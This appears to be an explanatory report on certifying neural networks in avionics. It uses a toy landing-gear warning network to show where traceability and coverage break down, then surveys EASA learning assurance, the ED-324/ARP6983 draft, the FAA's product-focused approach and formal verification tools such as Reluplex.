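Suppose a developer replaces the landing gear warning with a neural network and, to keep the network small, leaves out the check on the age of the sensor reading. The first input, `a`, is the altitude in thousands of feet. The second, `g`, is 1 if the gear is not locked and 0 if it is. The network has two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The horn sounds if the output is above zero.

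```
unit 1 = max(0, -0.8a + 1.5g + 0.3)
unit 2 = max(0,  0.6a - 0.5g + 0.4)
output = 0.5 × unit 1 - 0.6 × unit 2 - 0.2
```

The nine numbers are invented, but training produces numbers of the same kind. Four tests give these results:

| Test | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ft, gear not locked | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.076 | On |
| 900 ft, gear locked | 0 | 0.94 | −0.764 | Off |
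| 1,500 ft, gear not locked | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.380 | Off |
| 100 ft, gear not locked | 1.72 | 0 | 0.660 | On |

The network gives the right answer at every altitude from sea level up. The code that runs it is short (`fmax` returns the larger of two numbers):

```
1  for (i = 0; i < 2; i++)
2      unit[i] = fmax(0, w[i][0]*a + w[i][1]*g + bias[i]);
3  output = v[0]*unit[0] + v[1]*unit[1] + c;
4  horn = (output > 0);
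```

A developer could trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply each input by its weight and add the constant". The trace table would have no empty cells, but none of the requirements in it would concern landing gear. With different values for the nine numbers, the same four lines could sound the horn at 5,000 ft or never sound it.

The 1,000 ft limit from H1 does not appear anywhere in the network. When the gear is unlocked and the aircraft is near that height, the three formulas combine into output = 0.76 − 0.76`a`, which reaches zero when `a` is 1. All nine numbers contribute to that result, so no single weight implements the limit. Real networks are much harder to trace. Durand and colleagues point out that they often contain millions of parameters and different subsets matter for different inputs.

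### Low-level requirements that nobody wrote

In the hand-written version, a designer refined H1 into L1 and L2, and a reviewer checked them against H1. For the network, people write H1 and collect examples, and a training procedure uses the examples to set the weights.

Developers could call the weights low-level requirements, since a programmer can write code from them without further information. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) raises this possibility, along with treating the training data as detailed requirements. The white paper comes from a working group of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways. If the weights were requirements, however, a reviewer would have to judge whether −0.8 and 1.5 correctly refine H1, and neither number is right or wrong by itself.

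### Unintended behaviour with no line to remove

Like the program with the forgotten bench-mode line, the network does something nobody asked for. The horn sounds even with the gear locked if the aircraft is more than about 382 ft below sea level. At −1,000 ft, for example, unit 1 is 1.1, unit 2 is 0 and the output is 0.35. If the altimeter measures from sea level, a crew landing beside the Dead Sea would hear the warning with the wheels safely down, which would not happen with the hand-written code.

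No reviewer could delete this behaviour, because the same nine numbers also produce the correct behaviour. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing cannot show that a trained model fully implements its requirements, and that the usual activities cannot guarantee that it has no unintended behaviour.

Proof can recover part of what is lost. Delseny and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool that has proved properties of a network for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. One of these properties is that the network gives no unnecessary instructions to turn. Reluplex worked on a network with eight layers of 300 units, but not on the much larger networks that process images. A similar tool could find the Dead Sea error if somebody used it to check whether the horn ever sounds with the gear locked and included altitudes below sea level.

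### Full coverage from two tests

The first test in the table runs all four lines of code, which is full statement coverage. The second makes `output > 0` false. Each decision in this code has only one condition, so these two tests also satisfy MC/DC. Even if `fmax` contains a branch, the two tests cover both of its outcomes.

A much larger network could run on nearly the same code with longer loops, and full coverage would need hardly any more tests. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can be enough for 100% coverage. Covering each weight instead of each line of code would not help either. Delseny and colleagues call this "neither feasible nor useful", because the network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of all the weights.

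### Changes that spread

Suppose the manufacturer raises the altitude limit to 1,500 ft. In the hand-written program, an engineer changes one number in the requirements and one in the code, and can use the trace links to find which tests to repeat.

An engineer could move the limit in the network by changing the last constant from −0.2 to 0.18. The horn would then sound below 1,500 ft with the gear unlocked, as intended. But it would also sound below about 118 ft with the gear locked, in the last seconds of every normal landing.

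Developers would normally retrain the network instead, which can alter every weight. They could not determine what had changed in the behaviour by comparing the old and new weights. For example, doubling the three numbers that feed unit 1 and halving the 0.5 that follows it has no effect on the horn. Without a way to confine the effects of a change, developers cannot use change impact analysis to justify skipping any test.

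Delseny and colleagues tried to trace each choice a developer makes, such as how to set the weights before training, to its effect on safety. They found this "intractable in practice" and settled for studying effects on intermediate properties such as robustness.

### What the industry concluded in 2021

The aviation industry reached much the same conclusion. In April 2021, a joint SAE and EUROCAE working group published a Statement of Concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which checks existing software, hardware and system standards against the way developers build trained models. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reports that the group found these standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and concluded that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

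Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, summarise the concerns and report that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed them. Trained models do not fit conventional practices for capturing requirements, tracing them and representing the design. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that the usual checks are poor at detecting, and designers may be unable to explain what a model does. Many members of the working group come from companies that want to sell AI products, so they had little reason to overstate the obstacles.

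The group scheduled its first standard addressing the problem for 2022, according to *EUROCAE WG114*, a presentation by three of its leaders (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still unpublished in mid-2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its first edition will cover only levels C and D and will rely on learning assurance, which is evidence that developers found and corrected errors in the training process. The group has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

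The DEEL working group identified seven challenges, including specifying what a model should do, explaining its results and verifying it. It also questioned the existing standards' assumption that every software fault comes from somebody's mistake. A trained model generalises from limited data, so it can give wrong answers even if nobody made a mistake. Delseny and colleagues therefore argue that the current software standards do not apply to trained models.

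Aviation already accepts some software that depends heavily on measured data. A Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy sensor readings, relies on numbers that describe the noise. Checking the code is not enough, so a separate standard, DO-229, specifies tests for this use. Delseny and colleagues found this precedent only partly helpful. A Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model of how the aircraft moves, whereas a network that processes camera images has many inputs and no such model. Following the precedent would also require a new standard for every function a network performs.

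### A route through level D

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to certify a network under the existing rules, but only at level D. The system engineers train the network and give it to the software team as a design model, a description of the behaviour from which programmers can write code directly. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, describes a similar arrangement for conventional models.

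The written requirements behind the network then count as the high-level requirements, and the network stands in for the low-level ones. In the gear warning, H1 would be the high-level requirement and the nine numbers the low-level ones. Level D doesn't require developers to check or trace those numbers. They still have to test the program against H1 with normal and abnormal inputs, and a careful tester might try an altitude below sea level.

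At level C, reviewers would have to confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and testers would have to show that their tests cover them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this infeasible when people cannot understand the model. Developers could still achieve the required structural coverage, but it would be of little use as evidence.

Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a data file, like the separate file of altitude limits that DO-178C allows. This would require verifying all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a short list of limits but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

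The route works only because level D requires so little. This leniency matters more on a small drone, where a failure at this level could cause loss of control, than on an airliner, where the effects are minor.

Collins Aerospace has already agreed with the FAA on how to certify a network at this level. The company built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, who can ignore it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network complies with the regulations.

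### Attempts to rescue coverage

Researchers have tried since 2017 to invent a coverage measure that works for neural networks. Pei and colleagues introduced the first, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of units whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of every network they tested, but activated at most 34% of the units. Neuron coverage could therefore distinguish between test sets with identical code coverage.

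In 2019, Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks. In one version, the tester looks for a pair of tests where only one unit in a layer switches between active and inactive, and a unit in the next layer switches too.

Neither measure would reveal the problem with the gear warning, because the four tests in the table satisfy both without including an altitude below sea level. With a threshold of zero, the first test activates both units and achieves full neuron coverage. The four tests also satisfy the adapted MC/DC, because the first two show the effect of unit 1 and the last two show the effect of unit 2.

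The experimental results are mostly discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2021) compared several measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 empirical studies from 2019 onwards. One of the earliest of these studies found that high-coverage tests revealed errors mainly because researchers had created the tests by altering inputs to fool the network. On natural inputs, it found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate.

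Surprise coverage did better in some of these studies. It compares the activity each test causes inside the network with the activity caused by the training data, and measures how wide a range of differences the tests cover. A gear warning test at −1,000 ft would stand out, because no altitude above sea level makes unit 1 equal 1.1 while unit 2 is 0. But a 2025 study found that the correlations between coverage measures and errors did not hold across different datasets and test set sizes.

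Some results are more favourable. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that searching for high coverage uncovers fewer defects than searching directly for inputs that fool the network. However, retraining on the inputs from the direct search did not repair the defects found by the coverage search, so the two methods seem to find different problems. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests fail more often when they activate more of the units already suspected of causing errors. This could help a developer find the source of a known fault, but it does not show that a set of tests is thorough enough.

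The most recent dispute concerns NLC, a measure proposed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan and colleagues, 2021). It uses the variance of the units' outputs and how they vary together, and the paper reported that it correlates strongly with the ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC is not a proper coverage measure, since adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

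Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues add that most research in this field counts only inputs designed to fool a network as faults, and largely ignores ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong.

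Even a measure that reliably predicted faults in a network would do only part of what coverage does for conventional code. When tests miss a line of code, engineers can compare it with the requirements to find out why, but no requirement corresponds to a unit that stays inactive during testing.

### Looking for requirements inside a network

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network do. If it succeeded, engineers could in principle link those parts to requirements, but the gear warning shows how easily such a link could be wrong. At 900 ft, unit 1 is active when the gear is unlocked and inactive when it is locked, so an engineer might label it "gear not locked". That label would be wrong, because the unit is also active at 100 ft with the gear locked and inactive at 3,000 ft with the gear unlocked.

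Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that the available methods did not provide the interpretability that people expect in software certification, though the methods could help with development and with investigations after a failure. EASA's guidance suggests techniques such as heatmaps, which show which parts of an image influenced the output. A heatmap helps explain one result, but it does not connect a unit or a weight to a requirement. Where developers cannot fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the Collins project, the evidence concerns the network as a whole and does not link any internal part to a requirement.

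Some simpler trained models are easier to trace. A decision tree reaches its answer through explicit tests on its inputs, such as whether the altitude is below 1,000 ft. Delseny and colleagues write that developers can turn a finished tree into a complete set of low-level requirements. But they describe trees as unstable, and methods that combine many trees as inefficient on images. Durand and colleagues, who want to use neural networks to help aircraft land by camera, oppose limiting aviation to interpretable models because they expect more capable models to improve safety.

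## The view that tracing should move to data and training

Developers cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements, but they can record which images they trained the network on, who labelled those images and how they set up the training. EASA bases its approach to trained models on these records. Developers still trace requirements from the aircraft down to the component that contains the model. Below that, they trace data and training instead of design and code.

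EASA calls the resulting evidence learning assurance, which its *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) describes as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that people found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise, performing well on inputs not in the training data, and be robust, handling noise, bad conditions and unusual inputs.

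As with conventional software, the idea is to look for mistakes where people make them. With a trained model, many of these are in the data, such as a wrong label or a type of weather that was left out. People can inspect labels and weather records, even though they learn little from inspecting weights.

### From a system requirement to an onboard model

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through increasingly broad tests. In *CoDANN II* (2021), EASA and Daedalean, a company working on camera-based landing guidance, describe how they extended the V into a W for trained models. The first half of the W ends with a trained and tested model on the developers' computers. In the second half, the developers turn the model into onboard software and test it again.

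Suppose a company wants a model that finds the runway in a camera image during an approach. The figures here are invented, but the steps and links follow EASA's concept paper:

| Step | Runway example | What developers link |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Locate the runway's corners to within a set error from 3 miles out | Each requirement for the learned component to the system requirement it comes from |
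| Operating conditions | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, limited camera blur | Each condition for the component to the matching condition for the whole system, if there is one |
| Data requirements | Image resolution, accuracy of labels, share of snowy runways | Each data requirement to the operating condition it covers |
| Collection and labelling | Film approaches and mark the runway corners | Each data set to the original images, through every cleaning step |
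| Training | Fit the weights | Each version of the model to its data, settings and training software |
| Verification of the model | Try images that played no part in training | Tests to requirements, and results to the safety assessment |
| Conversion to onboard software | Adapt the model to the flight computer | The onboard model to the trained one, and its code to software requirements |
| Verification of the onboard model | Repeat the tests on the flight computer | Results to the requirements and to the trained model's results |

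Some operating conditions have no counterpart at the system level. Blur from a vibrating camera affects the model, for example, but whoever wrote the system requirements may never have considered it. EASA treats these added conditions as derived requirements, so developers must send them to the safety assessment, as they would the 200-millisecond limit in the gear warning.

Conventional rules apply again in the last two steps. DO-178C covers the code that runs the model, and developers must show that conversion has not changed the model's behaviour beyond an agreed tolerance. If they shrink the model by deleting weights or storing them less precisely, they must assess the effect as part of training. EASA adds that graphics processors, which many trained models run on, will need new hardware guidance.

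The concept paper sets objectives but mostly leaves the methods to developers. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) point out that developers have little guidance on how to get from the system's operating conditions to the component's conditions and then to the network, or how to maintain the links between them. They propose standard tables for both sets of conditions. They tried these on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its large tables of advice to pilots, and obtained more detailed conditions than earlier work on the same task. Their method addresses seven of EASA's objectives, but they say it is not enough for a complete safety argument.

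### How much data is enough

EASA wants developers to check whether the data are complete (covering all the operating conditions) and representative (with the conditions in the right proportions). One method it suggests is to divide each condition into ranges and count the images in every combination of ranges. With five ranges per condition, six conditions give 15,625 combinations and ten give almost 9.8 million. Many of these can't occur, but developers need images for the rest.

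Developers may fill gaps with altered or simulated images, though EASA would ideally like the final test images to come from real flights. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every background an image might contain, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. MLEAP, a research project EASA ran from 2022 to 2024 to find practical ways to meet these objectives, reached a similar view. In a presentation on the project, EASA describes ensuring data quality as "complex and costly".

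Developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data with the other two. Video frames can meet this rule and still put nearly identical images in different sets, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. A careful developer would therefore assign each flight or airport to only one set. If the final check reveals a problem and the developers retrain the model, they may also need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the model.

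A company that uses public or purchased images doesn't have to start its data record at the beginning if it explains how the supplier managed the data before the record starts. Few companies could use outside data without this exception, but the supplier's labelling mistakes may be hard to trace.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound. This is a limit, with a stated level of confidence, on the gap between the model's error rate during development and its error rate in service. The concept paper gives a classical formula:

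gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

*n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose *d* is one million, which is modest for a network that processes images, and the developers have a million images. With δ at 1%, the gap is less than 0.83. A model that made no errors on the training images could therefore be wrong on up to 83% of images in service and still satisfy the bound. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA writes that such bounds are "often too large" for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

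Developers can get a much tighter bound from the test set, because that calculation does not depend on the model's complexity. If the model makes no mistakes on 4,600 test images, the developers can be about 99% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. As with the 4,600 tests of a reactor protection system, this holds only if the test images are independent and resemble the images the camera will capture in service.

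An error rate of one in 1,000 is also not very low for a camera that takes ten images a second, because it allows a wrong answer every 100 seconds on average. Conventional software around the model could discard an isolated error by comparing it with the model's answers for the images before and after. But a model that misreads one unusual runway will probably misread it in hundreds of consecutive images, and an error rate averaged over all runways is a poor measure of how the model performs on that one.

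For robustness, developers add noise to the images and test the model in difficult conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the operating conditions, and on inputs designed to fool it. Proof can help, but EASA says current methods seem limited to local results. A tool might prove that small changes to one image cannot change the runway's reported position, but every other image would need a separate check.

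EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. This is one reason it restricts trained models to less critical functions.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's concept papers are not binding. Companies can use them to see what EASA is likely to ask for, and the agency can apply their objectives to individual projects. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them while they can still override it.

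EASA began turning this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency told Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal includes requirements for data traceability and independence between data sets. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific parts of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as its planned date.

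On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds models that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and operations in which no person may be present (EASA, 2026). A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA calls the operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who can't show which rule produced an answer can still show that the model produced it within the conditions they had declared. This is a much weaker claim, since a model can be wrong within those conditions.

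The industry's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also uses learning assurance and the W-shaped process. Its committee told the FAA in August 2025 that it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information and worked examples in June 2027, so early users may have to work without them.

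The draft and EASA's Issue 2 set similar but not identical limits. Ground-based air traffic systems use two other scales of rigour, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the strictest.

| | ED-324/ARP6983 draft | EASA's Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labelled examples (supervised) | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from unlabelled data (unsupervised) | No | Level D only |
| Learning in service | No | No |
| Strictest level on aircraft | C | C |
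| Strictest level for air traffic systems | SWAL 2 or AL 3 | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |

A company could therefore follow the draft for an air traffic system and find that EASA's guidance excludes it. For aircraft, both exclude anything above level C. Both also require developers to freeze the model after training. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, points out that a frozen model on suitable hardware can give the same output every time for the same input. Test results then remain valid as long as nobody changes the model.

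Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that the first might be a system that warns pilots of runway overruns, followed by one that detects other aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its recent work on AI but mentions no approval of either system.

### A complete record of a faulty model

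Data tracing is most useful after someone finds a problem. If a contractor mislabelled a batch of images, developers can identify every model version trained on them. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the record helps investigators look for the cause of an anomaly and confirms that the delivered model came from a known data set and training setup.

Tracing to data and training is less useful for predicting how a model will behave. Suppose the developers of the small gear warning network declare altitudes from sea level to 5,000 ft as its operating conditions, collect plenty of data for that range, and find that the network gives the right answer throughout it. The record is complete, but the horn will sound beside the Dead Sea even with the wheels safely down, because the altitude there is below sea level and outside the declared range.

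Learning assurance provides two chances to catch this. A reviewer of the operating conditions might know that some airfields are below sea level. EASA also expects the system to monitor its operating conditions in service, so it could detect that −1,000 ft is outside the declared range.

Both safeguards work only if someone has listed altitude as a condition. Suppose most of the runways in the camera model's training images are surrounded by grass, and the model has learned to look for a long grey strip with green on both sides. It might then report a motorway in a green valley as a runway. If the developers never listed the surroundings as a condition, their count of images will show no gap and the monitor will raise no alarm. The trace will lead to thousands of images, all correctly labelled.

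A link between a model and its training data also doesn't let a reviewer check one against the other, unlike the link between line 2 of the gear warning and L1. It records which images produced the weights, but a reviewer cannot tell from the images whether the weights are right.

### Process or finished product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. The agency wants developers to set measurable requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. The motorway error supports this concern, because only a test of the model's behaviour would reveal it.

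In February 2024, before the FAA raised its concern, SAE Update (2024) reported that the FAA, EASA and Brazil's regulator all strongly backed the committee's results. EASA has since raised concerns too, though mainly about whether the standard will be ready in time for EASA's rules and keep its full scope.

In their presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE replied that the draft does address the product. Developers must still assess hazards first, and cannot use the standard if that assessment gives a level above C. System-level requirements set the performance the model must reach, and once installed, the model counts as software that either qualifies or does not. This answers the criticism that the draft ignores the finished model, but it doesn't settle how much a thorough development record should count when the test evidence is thin.

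The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has almost the opposite complaint. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for critical functions if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Learning assurance makes the training inputs easier to track but leaves most of the processing inside a large network unexplained.

EASA came closest to answering the FAA in its September 2026 paper, where it wrote that it believes a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA's objectives already require developers to test the finished model against its requirements, before and after conversion, so the two agencies differ mainly in emphasis. Judging a model by its test results also requires some data tracing. A model can score well on images it was trained on, so an inspector needs the data record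 to check that the test images were not among them.

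## The view that the finished system should be judged by its behaviour

Testing a camera model on images of motorways will show whether it mistakes them for runways, which even a complete record of its data and training will not. Some engineers therefore want certification to depend mainly on whether the delivered system does what it should and does nothing harmful, however its makers produced it.

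Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous flight company Xwing, would set a performance requirement for the model and test whether it meets it, much as engineers qualify hardware. They "choose not to open the AI black box" because, they argue, there are too many network designs for regulators to certify each one, and the designs change too quickly. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told an industry panel that his company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

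The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, wants regulators to evaluate AI by its role in the whole system and to hold it to no stricter safety requirements than conventional technology with the same risk. This principle would not by itself make approval easier. A neural network in a level A function would still need evidence as strong as that for level A code, and the disagreement is about what evidence would be that strong.

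Durand and colleagues would still keep some tracing. At a minimum, developers would keep a versioned record of the model and of the images used for the final tests. A separate team would hold those images, and the developers would never see them. Records of the training data would help reproduce a model, but the case for certification would not depend on them.

### What the FAA wants developers to measure

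The FAA's rules for aircraft systems already concern performance. A manufacturer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. Under its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to apply existing requirements and methods to AI unless they prove inadequate. If they do, the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a method for that project and record it in an issue paper. The FAA intends to turn the lessons of several projects into general policy.

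EASA has worked in the opposite order, publishing general objectives before approving its first applications. A company dealing with the FAA has more freedom to propose its own evidence but knows less beforehand about what the agency will accept.

The roadmap does not list what developers should measure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the measurable requirements that the FAA wants for a finished model should cover six characteristics, which it has described in meetings with industry. For the model that finds the corners of a runway, they would raise questions like these:

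| Characteristic | Question about the runway model |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its answers match the labelled corners in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it report within its operating conditions, and what does it report outside them? |
| Expected error | How far off will it be on new images? |
| Level of confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for its accuracy? |
| Sensitivity | How far do the reported corners move if the image gets slightly brighter? |
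| Data completeness | Do the images cover the full range of permitted inputs? |

The behaviour question includes how a model behaves outside its declared conditions. The gear warning network works at every altitude from sea level up, but it gives a false alarm at −1,000 ft. A developer who also had to examine its behaviour outside the declared range would have a reason to test it at that altitude and find the fault.

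The FAA's list includes data completeness, which is a property of the data, so the list covers part of how developers made the model. Durand, who now works at the air taxi company Joby Aviation, told the same panel as Ford that developers must prove their training data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that this is hard.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins chose a modest function, its level D adviser on cruising altitude, for its first attempt at certifying a neural network. A conventional algorithm could already suggest the best altitude but needed a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with the small network. Ford said the purpose was to test the route to certification, and that Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

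In a white paper for the FAA, Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, how engineers collected and prepared the training data, and which tools and settings they used in training. Collins also reported tests of whether the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

The FAA and Collins recorded the method they agreed on in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network got no easier treatment for being a small part of a larger system. This kind of issue paper settles how a company may show compliance but does not approve the equipment.

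The case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network under its existing regulations. It provides little evidence that judging behaviour can replace tracing in more critical software, because level D does not require developers to trace requirements to code. The task was also unusually easy to check, because a conventional algorithm already calculates good answers and developers can use it to produce as many test cases as they like. No such algorithm exists for finding a runway in an arbitrary photograph, so people have to label the images or generate them in a simulator.

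### Intent, correctness and innocuity

For more critical systems, the FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called the Overarching Properties. It replaces a long list of development objectives with three properties that the product must have:

| Property | What developers must show | How the gear warning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want | H1 measures altitude from sea level, so the horn stays silent at Denver |
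| Correctness | The system meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions | The programmer types 1400 instead of 1000 |
| Innocuity | Anything the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect | The forgotten bench-mode line silences the horn |

Developers show that a product has these properties through an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a claim with premises and each premise with evidence. The safety cases that British nuclear regulators ask for have the same purpose. An assurance case consists mainly of reasons, whereas Holloway and Graydon had trouble finding stated reasons for many of DO-178C's objectives. A reviewer can reject a premise or ask for better evidence for it. But there is no fixed checklist, so the result depends heavily on whether the reviewer notices what the argument leaves out.

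In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a General Electric study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit, in which a filter rejects unsuitable images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's angle and its distance from the centre line. A flight management computer combines the three results and instructs the autopilot. The other software and hardware could still follow conventional standards such as DO-178C.

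Under Intent, most of the conventional tracing above the network remains. The study has a system requirement to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway, and a high-level requirement for the network to calculate it from a filtered image. The low-level requirement is that the training images include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the network's output. Paul and colleagues label it a derived requirement and link it to the hazard of misleading steering data. None of these sample requirements specifies how accurate the angle must be, though a complete statement of intent would have to.

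Showing that the system is correct still involves linking requirements to tests. Developers test the network after training and again on the computer that will run it, using data not used in development. They connect measurements such as accuracy and robustness to the safety assessment through the requirements, without tracing individual weights.

The study's test results show why one overall accuracy figure would be poor evidence. Its network trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway in four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. On the test images, its squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. The average over all the test images is about 6.4, which overstates the daytime error and greatly understates the error at night.

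Innocuity is affected most, because reviewers cannot divide a network into required and unrequired parts. Paul and colleagues trace hazards instead. Developers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then link each to a requirement that addresses it, either on the network's own component or on the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management computer must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

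This requirement would catch a network that gave three different answers. But if the three units ran the same network, they could all make the same mistake about a dark runway, and the computer would have no disagreement to announce. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete for a real-world system. The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

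The framework is not yet an established alternative to DO-178C. Paul and colleagues had previously tried it on a level D system, and they say it needs more work before it is practical across different levels of risk. In Europe, EASA has accepted in a published report that new technologies may sometimes need alternatives to the usual standards.

### What can be proved about a network

Tests can only try some of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover a whole range of them. The gear warning network is small enough to show how this works. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the horn never sounds while the gear is locked, at any altitude from sea level up.

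Each hidden unit is either active or fixed at zero. Once the developer knows which, the network reduces to a simple formula. With the gear locked and the altitude `a` in thousands of feet, only two combinations are possible above sea level:

- **Below 375 ft**, both units are active and the output is −0.76`a` − 0.29.
- **From 375 ft up**, only unit 2 is active and the output is −0.36`a` − 0.44.

Both formulas are negative for every altitude in their range, so the horn cannot sound. Two calculations therefore cover infinitely many altitudes. If the developer extends the range below sea level, the first formula becomes positive at about −382 ft and the proof fails, which exposes the false alarm.

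A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools such as Reluplex, which searches for any input that breaks a stated property, save work by ruling out large groups of combinations at once.

Reluplex became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The system's designers had stored the best advice for each situation in tables too large for certified flight computers, so they proposed approximating the tables with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, used it to prove several properties of these networks. One was that a network would not report the way clear when another aircraft was close, directly ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that violated some of the other properties they checked.

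An encounter between two aircraft involves a series of decisions, so proving that one piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore combined proof with a model of how aircraft move. They used proof tools to find all the advice a network could give in each small region of possible situations. They then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go next, and repeated this until the encounter was over. If none of the possible paths led to a collision, the system was safe.

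They proved this for networks modelled on the wider ACAS X family of systems, some giving horizontal advice and others vertical. The proof assumed limits on how the aircraft would manoeuvre. When Julian and Kochenderfer loosened those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, but they could restore the guarantee by changing how the system chose its advice, for example by making it issue alerts more readily. The result is much closer to what a passenger cares about than a trace link is, but it depends on pilots and aircraft staying within the assumed limits.

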